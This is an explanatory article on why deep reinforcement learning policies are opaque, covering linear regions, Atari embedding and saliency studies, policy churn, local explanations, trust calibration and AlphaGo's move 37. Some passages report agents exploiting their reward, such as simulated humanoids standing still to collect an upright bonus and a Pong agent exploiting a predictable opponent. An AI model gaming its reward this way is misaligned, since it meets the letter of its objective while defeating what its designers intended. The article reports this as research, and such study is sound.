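# Why Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Are Opaque and Often Baffle Human Observers

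## How a deep reinforcement learning policy makes a choice, and what opacity means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In deep RL, the part that learns is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers have used deep RL to train programs that play video games and board games, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

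Many of these systems match or beat people at their task, but few come with an explanation. *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork* (Lewis, Li and Sycara, 2020) describes the inner logic of deep RL systems as hard to understand even for their designers. The paper contrasts them with earlier programs such as Teiresias, a 1970s system that could justify a conclusion by displaying the chain of rules that led to it. A deep RL system has no such chain to display.

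### Agent, reward and policy

The agent is the system that acts, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles, and takes an action, such as pressing a button or turning a motor. The environment then supplies a reward, a single number that in a video game is usually the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and in deep RL that rule is a neural network.

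Training aims at the total reward over time, which researchers call the return. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discounted return from time t is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where r stands for the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delay of a hundred steps shrinks a reward to about 37 percent of its face value. With γ = 0.9 the same delay shrinks it to almost nothing, so the designer's choice of γ settles how far ahead it pays to look.

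Value is the return an agent can expect. Each situation has a value, and so does each action available in it. Some networks estimate the value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Others output the action itself, or a probability for each action.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a toy game with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two actions, left and right. Between them sits a layer of three units. Each unit adds up the inputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With weights invented for the purpose, the three units are:

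- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁ − 0.6)

The list (h₁, h₂, h₃) is an embedding, meaning the numbers by which a layer of the network represents the current situation. The last layer turns the embedding into an estimated value for each action:

- left = 3h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃
- right = h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃

At two nearby points the network gives these results:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Embedding (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
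|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 | left |
| (0.5, 0.6) | (0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | right |

Each input changed by only 0.1, but the choice flipped. Between the two points, the second unit switched off and the third switched on. When units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off, substitution gives left = 5x₁ + x₂ − 3 and right = 2x₁ − 1. When units 1 and 3 are on and unit 2 is off, it gives left = 5x₁ − x₂ − 1.8 and right = −x₁ + 5x₂ − 2.2. Both pairs of rules are linear, but increasing x₂ raises the value of left under the first pair and lowers it under the second. Someone who applied the first pair at the second point would get 0.1 for left and 0 for right, and would predict the wrong action.

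Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the three lines cut the plane of inputs into seven regions, each with its own linear rule. Any network built from ReLU units also divides its inputs into regions with linear rules. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the function as f(x) = Wᵣx + bᵣ for every input x in region r. They label each region by which units are on (1) or off (0), so the two points above lie in regions 110 and 101.

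Cohan and colleagues found that training only modestly increases the number of regions in the situations an agent visits most, where smaller regions would allow finer control. They studied small networks of 32 to 192 units that learned to move four simulated bodies. Along the path of the finished policy, the number of boundaries the agent crossed rose by only about 50 percent over training. Paths made of random actions passed through regions of similar density. Most of the regions therefore exist before training, which mainly adjusts the rules that apply inside them. Counting regions measures how complicated a network could be and reveals little about what it has learned.

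### The same computation with 1.7 million weights

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Its input is four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Three layers of small image filters process the frames and pass the result to a last hidden layer of 512 units. The network then uses the outputs of those units to compute a value for each joystick action. It has about 1.7 million weights, and 1.6 million of them connect the final filter layer to the 512 units.

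Printed at 3,000 numbers to a page, the weights would fill about 570 pages. The printout would be complete, so a reader could take any screen, do the calculations by hand and find which action the agent will take, but would have no explanation for that action beyond the arithmetic.

The network is hard to interpret partly because the effect of a single weight depends on the input. In the toy network, the weight of 2 that links h₃ to "right" makes no difference at the first point, because the third unit is off there. The Atari network has more than 20,000 such units, and which of them are on changes with the picture. A linear rule describes the network's output for the current screen, but it has 28,224 coefficients for each action and may no longer hold at the next frame. The quantities computed between input and output also lack names. A programmer who writes a game-playing program by hand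 might define a variable for the distance from ball to paddle, whereas training produces only units numbered 1 to 512. Researchers later found some order in those 512 numbers, but they had to run experiments on the working agent to do so.

### Three sources of difficulty

Deep RL policies usually have many inputs. They are nonlinear, spread concepts over many units, and learn from reward without human examples. Considering each of these properties separately is more informative than blaming them all together for the policies' opacity, as people tend to do.

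Having many inputs can make a policy's choices impossible to explain briefly, but it doesn't by itself make it hard to calculate what would happen if an input were different. Suppose a policy has a thousand inputs but is purely linear, so that the score of an action is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ plus a constant. Nobody can hold a thousand terms in mind. Still, each weight works the same way everywhere, so raising x₇ by one changes the score by w₇, whatever the other 999 inputs are. A program can also sort the thousand contributions to any given choice by size. If ten of them make up nearly the whole difference between two actions, those ten are a short and accurate explanation. If all thousand are about equal, an accurate explanation has to include them all.

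**Nonlinearity and spread-out concepts.** Nonlinearity does little by itself to make a policy opaque. The toy network is nonlinear, but it has only two inputs, so one can see its entire policy by colouring each point on a sheet of paper according to the action chosen there. The toy network also shows how a concept can be spread across units. At the first point, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ − 1, so the two units together determine x₁, but neither does alone. In a layer of 512 units, a concept such as "the ball is about to get past the paddle" may be spread over hundreds of units in this way, while each of those units also helps represent other concepts.

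A policy is hard to understand when it is nonlinear and has many inputs. Ranking the inputs by their contributions gives an answer that holds only within one region of the input space, because the weights that matter change from region to region. The policy's choices also can't be drawn as a coloured map on paper when the input has 28,224 dimensions.

**Learning from reward.** Isolating the effect of reward requires policies that are simple in form but learned entirely from reward. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies on six standard tasks in which a simulated body must swim, hop, run or walk. The linear policies came close to published neural network results on most tasks, with 6,440 points against 6,482 for the humanoid, 3,651 against 3,668 for a one-legged hopper, and 4,607 against 5,007 for a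 four-legged "ant".

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, also simplified the training. Their method starts with every weight at zero. It adds a small random change to the weights and runs the simulation, then subtracts the same change from the original weights and runs it again. After trying a batch of such changes, it uses only the total reward of each run to shift the weights towards the versions that earned more. The best humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest reward in the literature at the time. Each policy is a table of 6,392 numbers, one for each pairing of the humanoid's 376 measurements with its 17 joint commands, and involves no neural network.

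Some of the results were still bizarre. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training from a hundred random starting conditions, some humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirl. In other runs, the simulated bodies stood still for a thousand steps. The benchmark gave the humanoid 5 points for each step it stayed upright, so standing still scored close to 5,000. Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training to get the bodies moving.

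This explanation lies in the reward function, so nobody would have found it by studying the 6,392 weights. A reward defines success but not how to achieve it, and trial and error can settle on methods that no person would demonstrate. As a result, even a very simple policy can behave strangely.

The linear policies were brittle too. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their walker did well when it started upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. Their swimmer could not turn once something had changed its heading. They attributed these failures to training, which began every run from nearly the same position. When they varied the starting positions, even a linear walker learned to rise from the ground, although policies with more complex features walked more efficiently. So when a policy fails in an unfamiliar situation, the depth of its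 network is not necessarily the cause.

The inputs in these experiments were mostly joint positions and velocities, which engineers had already picked out and named. A linear rule over raw pixels would probably do worse, because what one pixel means depends on the rest of the picture.

### Opacity, unpredictability and surprise

A policy is opaque when there is no short, true account of why it acts as it does, even if every weight is known. Neither the 570-page printout nor a plausible story that does not match the computation counts as such an account. Lewis and colleagues draw a related distinction between interpretability, which concerns how an algorithm works, and explainability, which covers explanations produced afterwards that may not describe the mechanism. Such an explanation can satisfy a user without making the policy any less opaque.

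Opacity differs from unpredictability, which is an observer's inability to foresee what the agent will do. Both differ from surprise, a single event that goes against what someone expected. A humanoid that hops on one leg under a linear policy surprises people the first time they see it, even though anyone can write out its rule in full. After that it is easy to predict, because it keeps hopping. A deep network that plays Pong is opaque, yet any spectator can foresee that the paddle will move to where the ball is heading. The best-known surprise in the field, move 37 of a Go match in 2016, also came from an opaque system, which may be one reason people so often confuse opacity with surprise.

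Opacity and unpredictability need different remedies. Watching an agent for long enough can make it predictable without making it less opaque. Examining the network's internal computations may accurately explain one choice but still leave the next one hard to predict.

### Predictability and legibility

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties of a robot's motion in terms of what an observer can infer. Motion is predictable to the extent that it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible to the extent that an observer who does not know the goal can quickly and confidently infer the correct one from the motion.

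Motion can be predictable without being legible, that is, without letting an observer quickly infer its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give an example in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. A robot hand reaches for a green object that stands next to a red one. Anyone who knew that green was the target would expect the direct path. But for anyone who did not know, the first part of that path would fit the red object almost as well. A path that bends away from the red object makes the target clear much sooner, but nobody would have predicted the detour.

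In their model, the observer expects efficient motion, and a cost C, such as path length, measures inefficiency. A path ξ has the predictability score exp(−C[ξ]), so longer paths are exponentially less expected. For legibility, the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal. The probability of a goal, given the motion so far, is proportional to the probability of that motion given the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

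In an invented layout, the hand starts at (0, 0), the green object is at (1, 4) and the red one is at (−1, 4). Paths are scored only by length, with shorter ones scoring higher. Both goals are equally likely at first, and the calculation includes only the shortest way to finish the reach towards each. Halfway along the direct path to green, at (0.5, 2), the observer gives green a probability of 61 percent. If the hand swings out through (1.5, 2) instead, the probability at that point is 76 percent, but the predictability score of the whole path is about a third lower.

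Dragan and Srinivasa also tested such motions on people with no experience of robots. Departing somewhat from the expected path often helped convey the goal, but beyond a certain point, exaggeration confused the participants and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

Both definitions depend on the observer having the right cost function in mind, and Dragan and Srinivasa say that a key challenge is finding the one each observer expects. This is harder when a policy is trained by reward. Someone who believes the humanoid's task is to walk like a person will misjudge one that collects 5 points a step for standing still, although it is behaving quite efficiently according to the reward it was trained on.

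### Trust and its calibration

Opacity becomes a practical problem when people have to work with a system. Researchers call the closest form of such work human-autonomy teaming. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes it as interdependent collaboration between people and autonomous agents with distinct roles and shared goals. The success of this collaboration depends partly on trust.

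Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation* gives the widely used definition of trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is separate from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and it leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust, where a person trusts the system less than its abilities warrant, leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

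Lee and See add that calibrating trust means adjusting it for each of a system's functions and for changes in the situation, as well as getting the overall level right. This is hard to do with learned policies. The walker studied by Rajeswaran and colleagues deserved considerable trust when undisturbed but none after a push, and its ordinary performance did not reveal the difference.

Trust can rest on performance (what the system does), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). Opacity removes most of the basis in process, and purpose is a weak basis when the reward may favour something the designers did not intend. That leaves performance, and Lee and See report that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile. However, Lewis and colleagues cite earlier research finding that faults do not necessarily reduce trust when people know about them beforehand, possibly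 because knowing how a system may fail removes some of the uncertainty. A pilot or an operator might therefore rely sensibly on an opaque policy without understanding how it chooses, provided that someone has identified where it fails.

Researchers disagree about how to measure the calibration of trust. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) prefer to calibrate people's behaviour, such as which tasks they hand over and when they take back control, because observers can measure it directly. They warn against calibrating the trust people report in questionnaires, and cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise reported trust, but people's use of the system did not rise with it.

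## Atari players: looking for reasons inside the network

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which played about as well as a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. Researchers have since often used Atari games to test explanations of deep RL, because anyone can follow the action on the screen and researchers can pause, replay and alter the game.

Researchers have looked for the reasons behind the agents' choices in two main ways. Some have mapped the 512 numbers of the last hidden layer to see which situations the network groups together. Others have marked the parts of the screen that most affect its output. Both approaches produced convincing accounts of what the agents were doing, but some of these accounts failed when tested, and there may be little to explain about many individual choices.

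### Mapping the embedding

The embedding of a single screen is a point in 512 dimensions, too many to picture. To plot such points on a page, researchers use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. For *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the embeddings of 120,000 game states while a trained DQN played. They reduced each embedding from 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then ran t-SNE on the result.

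The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It gives every pair of states a similarity pᵢⱼ, which falls with their distance d in the original space along a bell curve, roughly exp(−d²/2).
2. It scatters the points at random on the page and gives every pair a second similarity qᵢⱼ, which falls with their distance on the page as 1/(1 + d²).
3. It moves the points little by little to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

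The mismatch grows quickly when similar states lie far apart on the page, but hardly at all when dissimilar states lie close together. Small neighbourhoods are therefore fairly reliable, but longer distances are not, because the two curves have different shapes. If we ignore the scaling that makes each set of similarities add up to 1, an original distance of 1 becomes about 0.8 on the page, 3 becomes 9.4, and 4 becomes 55, so wide gaps between clusters are partly a product of the method.

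The DeepMind team made such a map for Space Invaders from two hours of play by the agent and half an hour by a person. States from both fell into overlapping clusters, which the team took as a sign that the embedding also works for situations another player creates.

Zahavy and colleagues used their maps to work out the agent's strategies. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good plan is to dig a tunnel at one side so the ball can bounce above the wall. Three neighbouring clusters held screens in which the agent was digging on the left. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed there until it had finished the tunnel. Another cluster held screens in which a bug in the emulator had let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these screens the same high values as those with a finished tunnel, which suggests that the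 embedding reflects what is about to happen as well as what the screen looks like.

The maps also helped explain bad play. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver, but the estimated value did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach. The agent never collected more than two divers. Shooting an enemy earns points at once, but divers earn points only after the player has collected six and surfaced. DQN's training also capped every reward at 1, which shrank the bonus for a full load.

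These accounts depend on more than the map. Zahavy and colleagues wrote programs to extract features such as ball position and oxygen level from each screen, coloured the map's points by those features and looked for patterns. They would have missed patterns in any feature they had not thought to extract.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, found the maps unstable as well. The layout changed drastically when they halved the number of states or changed the random seed, and t-SNE split whole groups into many small, scattered pieces. They also point out that an Atari game shows nearly the same scenery every time, so states in one cluster may simply look alike. Such a cluster would not be evidence that the network groups states by meaning.

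To get around this, they turned to Procgen, a set of games that generates new scenery for each level. They trained a small extra network alongside the policy to place each embedding on a plane and sort it into one of eight groups. After training, the layout no longer depends on a random seed. In the game Ninja, one group showed the agent walking along a ledge before jumping to a higher one, and another showed it jumping to a ledge at the same height or lower. Fifteen raters generally agreed that the clips in each group showed a single skill. Screens within a group also differed more in their pixels than screens grouped by an untrained network (an average distance of 142 versus 88 in Ninja), so the grouping can't rest on appearance alone.

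Zhang and colleagues then tested one of their interpretations. In Jumper, the agent searches for a carrot using a radar dial. One group of screens seemed to show the agent about to touch a carrot below it, but some of those screens had no carrot. When the researchers erased the carrot from a screen that had one, it stayed in the same group. They concluded that the grouping depended on the radar.

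It is less clear whether ordinary policies organise their embeddings this way. Training the extra network also changes the embedding, and the policy receives the group number as an input. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear clusters in a t-SNE map of a standard agent without the extra network.

A map of embeddings also covers only one network, which makes agents hard to compare. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead maps the contents of the console's memory, which mean the same thing for every agent. This map shows where different agents go in the game, but not how their networks represent it.

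### Marking the pixels that matter

A saliency map shows which parts of the input most affect the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, compute it by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the output changes. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask whose values are close to 1 at the chosen point and fade towards 0 around it. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, so I′ matches the blurred copy near the point and the original elsewhere. The researchers preferred a blur to a grey square because a square would add edges and colours of its own. The saliency of the point is

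S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u lists the network's scores for the actions before it converts them into probabilities. A second map does the same for the estimated value of the situation. With a frame of 80 by 80 pixels and a blur at every fifth pixel in each direction, a map takes 256 blurs.

Suppose a network scores three actions at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and a blur changes the scores to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5. The saliency is ½(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.2, but the first action still scores highest. If the scores start at 1.01, 1.00 and 0.5 and the blur swaps the first two, the saliency is only 0.0001, although the preferred action has changed. A bright patch therefore marks a large effect on the scores, but not necessarily on the choice of action.

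Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to revise what they had inferred from watching their Pong agent play. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. At first they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent lined up the shot, the maps were bright around its own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, even at the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because this opponent always responded the same way.

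The researchers also tested their saliency maps on a case where they already knew the answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. A control group received random pixels there. Both groups played at or above human level and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the saliency maps showed clearly which agents relied on the hints. The maps also helped with debugging. When they showed that weak Ms. Pac-Man agents ignored the ghosts, the researchers checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught.

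Another technique synthesises the input that most strongly activates a chosen part of the network. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports that the usual versions fail on RL networks, producing images far from any valid game state. The paper's modified method generated recognisable Seaquest screens of risky situations, with low oxygen or enemies close by.

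### Testing the stories by changing the game

The hint-pixel test shows that a saliency map can locate something the policy relies on. Researchers usually want to know more, such as whether the Breakout agent aims at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim by Zahavy and colleagues that their Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

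Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of their trained agents' behavior that they had formed by watching saliency maps. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. Toybox then draws the new screen by its normal rules, whereas blurring a patch of the screen produces an image the game would never show.

The first explanation was that the Breakout agent had learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel and steer the ball towards it. If so, the tunnel should remain salient when the whole wall of bricks moves sideways. Instead, its saliency depended heavily on its position, falling when the bricks moved left and rising when they moved right. Mirroring the layout also changed the saliency pattern.

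The other two stories came from Amidar, a Pac-Man-like game in which the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so perhaps the agent used it to guide its route. Zahavy and colleagues had raised a similar worry about DQN, which often failed on Breakout's second wall of bricks, a screen that differs from the first only in the score. Atrey and colleagues reset the Amidar score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, mostly by causing it to die early, but the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way in every case. The agent's play did depend on the score, but the score's saliency didn't indicate which changes would harm play.

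Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on it. This contradicted the last story, in which people watching the maps thought enemies became more salient as they approached because the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger.

The experiments did not support any of the three explanations. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Their Breakout experiment measured how saliency changed when the bricks moved, but not where the agent sent the ball. The result means the map can't be used as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent might still do so. A policy that always digs in the same place could do well without any general concept of a tunnel.

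### When two actions are almost equally good

Often very little favours the chosen action over the others, although explaining the choice assumes that something did. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. Suppose a network estimates the value of moving left at 10.02 and of moving right at 10.01, a gap of 0.01. If the first estimate falls by 0.006 and the second rises by the same amount, they become 10.014 and 10.016, and the agent moves right instead.

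If the original estimates were correct, the switch lowers the expected return by 0.01, or a tenth of one percent. An observer sees the agent go the opposite way and looks for a reason, but the only reason is that the ranking of two nearly equal estimates reversed.

Such errors can still add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that lost 0.01 at every step would lose a discounted total of 0.01 + 0.0099 + 0.009801 + ... = 1, or about 10 percent of the return in this example.

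The DeepMind team published an example from Pong in which the values of the actions diverge as the choice begins to matter. While the ball was still travelling toward the agent's side, DQN assigned every action a value of about 0.7. Once the paddle had to move up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stayed high but the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point. It makes sense to ask why the agent moved up at that moment, but there may be no good answer for a paddle movement a second earlier, when all the actions had about the same value.

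### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the share of states in which a single update of the network's weights during training changed the highest-valued action. In a typical DQN run on Atari, that action changed in about 10 percent of all states, although the update used only 32 remembered moments of play. The average over their tests was about 9 percent for an improved version of DQN and 6 percent for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory.

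Even specialists were surprised by how quickly an agent's preferred actions change during training. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 deep RL practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 percent of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured rate was about 10 percent of states per update. At that rate, an agent changes its preferred action in the average state about a million times over ten million updates.

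Most of this change does not make the agent any better. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5 percent of states with each update late in training, when the agent was arguably playing perfectly and its score had stopped changing. A finished agent's preferences no longer change, because its weights are fixed, but many of them depend on when training stopped.

Small action gaps are part of the cause of churn. A training method that widens the gaps reduced churn substantially. But the switches did not occur mainly between buttons that do the same thing, and churn persisted when the researchers held the training data fixed. It dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear method. Schaul and colleagues think churn arises from the combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which every update can shift the values of all actions in all states. *Improving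 Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that in agents with separate value and policy networks, unintended changes in one network affect the training of the other.

Churn may also be useful. Agents in training usually take some random actions to discover better ones. In many games, Schaul and colleagues could remove these random actions without hurting performance. But performance often collapsed when they also made the agent act on an old copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. Churn had apparently been supplying much of the variety the agent needed to learn.

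### Many policies with the same return

An agent can change its preferences so often without losing points because many different policies earn the same return. Schaul and colleagues define a policy's null space as the set of policies that have the same value as it in every state. They measure the size of a null space by the largest share of states in which two of its policies choose different actions. Null spaces are large when some actions have no effect, such as while a character is falling, or when several routes lead to the same place.

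In a square grid of 16 points with the goal in the top left corner, suppose an agent can move up or left and each step carries the same penalty. Both moves lie on a shortest path at nine of the 15 other points, and only one does at the remaining six. That gives 2⁹ = 512 policies, all of them optimal from every starting point. A policy that always goes up first and one that always goes left first differ at nine of the 15 points, or 60 percent. If a trained agent goes up first, it does so because of accidents of its training, such as the random starting weights, and not because of anything in the reward.

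Policies that earn the same return in a test can perform differently under other conditions. The agents that read the hint pixels scored as well as those that watched the game, but they would presumably fail without the hints.

### Directions that flip a decision

A choice can also flip because the picture changes. If the gap between two actions is 0.01 and a certain change to the pixels narrows it by 0.5 per unit, a change of 0.02 units closes it. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) looks for the changes to which a policy is most sensitive. Each is a direction in input space, meaning a list of how much to brighten or darken every pixel.

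For a state s with preferred action a\*, Korkmaz computes the gradient g of −log π(a\* | s′), where π(a\* | s′) is the probability of choosing a\* in a slightly altered state s′. The gradient is the direction in which this probability falls fastest. Korkmaz collects these gradients over ten episodes, averages the matrices ggᵀ into a matrix L, and takes the eigenvector G of L with the largest eigenvalue. G is the single direction that best fits the gradients from all the states. It has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. In Pong, G was strongest in the strip where the agent's paddle moves.

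Korkmaz tests whether the same weakness appears under other conditions by computing a second direction G′ for them and taking the ratio G′ᵀLG′ / GᵀLG. The ratio is 1 if G′ captures the original sensitivity as well as G does, and 0 if it captures none of it.

| Game | Second run, nothing changed | Brightness and contrast | Rotation | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
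| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

In Freeway, two ordinary runs have almost exactly the same sensitive direction, so the weakness comes more from the policy than from any one screen. In Pong, the directions overlap by only about half. Changes to the picture that Korkmaz classes as imperceptible shift the weak spots, sometimes almost completely. A description of what the policy is sensitive to may therefore no longer hold when the lighting changes.

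Korkmaz found that policies trained to keep the same choice under small disturbances still had shared sensitive directions, concentrated in different parts of the screen. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more from moment to moment than that of ordinary policies. Korkmaz's earlier work had found that natural changes such as rotation and blurring damaged performance more than disturbances designed to fool the network, and that policies trained this way performed worse than ordinary ones under the natural changes.

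### What local explanations offer now

A local explanation covers one decision in one situation. Recent methods can make such explanations exact, at least in small worlds. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes a game state by a few named variables, such as the position of a taxi and the location of its passenger. Changing a number by one, or swapping one category for another, counts as one step. The algorithm searches outwards from the actual state step by step, querying the policy in each state it reaches. It returns the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the original in which the agent would take the same action, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes that would make it choose a different one.

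They tried this on Taxi, a simple game in which a cab fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. When the cab stood on the passenger's square, a fully trained DQN picked the passenger up, and the robustness region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the cab or the passenger by one step changed the action. A sensible policy should behave this way, since a pickup depends on where the cab and passenger are, not on the destination. In a state where the cab had to drive south, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained version of the network drove north there, away from the passenger, and its region contained a single state.

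Unlike a saliency map, this explanation involves no guess about what the agent has noticed, because every statement in it comes from querying the policy. However, it does not include how much worse a different action would have been. In a second game, where the agent must reach a goal square in a small empty room, Elashkin and Grumberg found a state where the agent moved forward but would have turned after almost any change, and they called the decision brittle. A small region could just as well mean that two routes were about equally good. If the network estimates the value of each action, reporting the action gap alongside the region would help to tell the two cases apart.

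Atari screens remain a problem for this approach. The search takes longer as the region grows, and Elashkin and Grumberg warn that counterfactuals may mean little to people when the variables are raw pixels. For example, knowing that the agent would have moved left if one of 28,224 pixels had been slightly darker explains very little. An editable version of a game, such as Toybox, could supply better variables, but someone has to build one for each game.

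Rachum, Amitai and colleagues argue in *BXRL* (2026) that single decisions are often the wrong thing to explain. They imagine a music service that plays the same song, *The Final Countdown*, for 10 percent of requests. Each of these choices is unremarkable on its own, and only the pattern needs explaining. In the surveys they examined, 105 papers dealt with single actions and 192 with whole policies, but no method let a user pick out a recurring behaviour and ask what caused it.

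Rachum and colleagues propose defining a behaviour as a function m that assigns each policy a number, which is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For an Atari agent, one could collect a fixed set of Breakout screens and let m be the agent's average probability of moving left in them. Explaining why the agent keeps going left then means explaining why m is high. Since m depends smoothly on the network's weights, researchers could in principle trace its value back to the training experiences that raised it. Rachum and colleagues outline how three existing methods could be adapted to do this and provide a driving simulator for testing them, but they have not yet built an explanation method.

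## Go and Stratego: strong moves that experts did not expect

Many of the Atari agents' choices were close to arbitrary, because several actions were about equally good. Board-game programs have also made moves that strong players would have rejected but that worked. In Go, such moves come from deep search and from a reward based only on winning. In Stratego, another cause is that good play has to be partly random, because players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces.

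### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals of the time. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth.

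Players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it against stones on the third line. White's natural reply is to extend parallel to the edge. Each stone White adds on the third line secures about two points between itself and the edge, which Black can reasonably concede in return for influence over the centre. On the fourth line each stone secures about three, which professionals considered too much to concede. The commentators were briefly speechless and some people suspected a bug, according to *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

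Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He lost the game and the match, the latter by four to one. He said the move had changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he now thought was creative. DeepMind's chief executive also calls the move creative in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). But one of the engineers described AlphaGo as "really a very, very simple program". Dean (2026) quotes this remark in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* and largely agrees with it.

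DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. According to Dean, the figure came from a network trained to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. Someone choosing at random among 250 possible moves would pick any given one 40 times as often, so the network had in effect learned that people avoid this move. The estimate is rough because such networks are least reliable about rare events. It also describes strong players on a server rather than professionals of Lee's rank, and it doesn't measure how good the move was.

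AlphaGo's only information about how people would see Move 37 was the low probability it assigned to a human playing it. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a magazine article, described this more dramatically, saying that the machine "knew" the move would make no sense to people and played it anyway.

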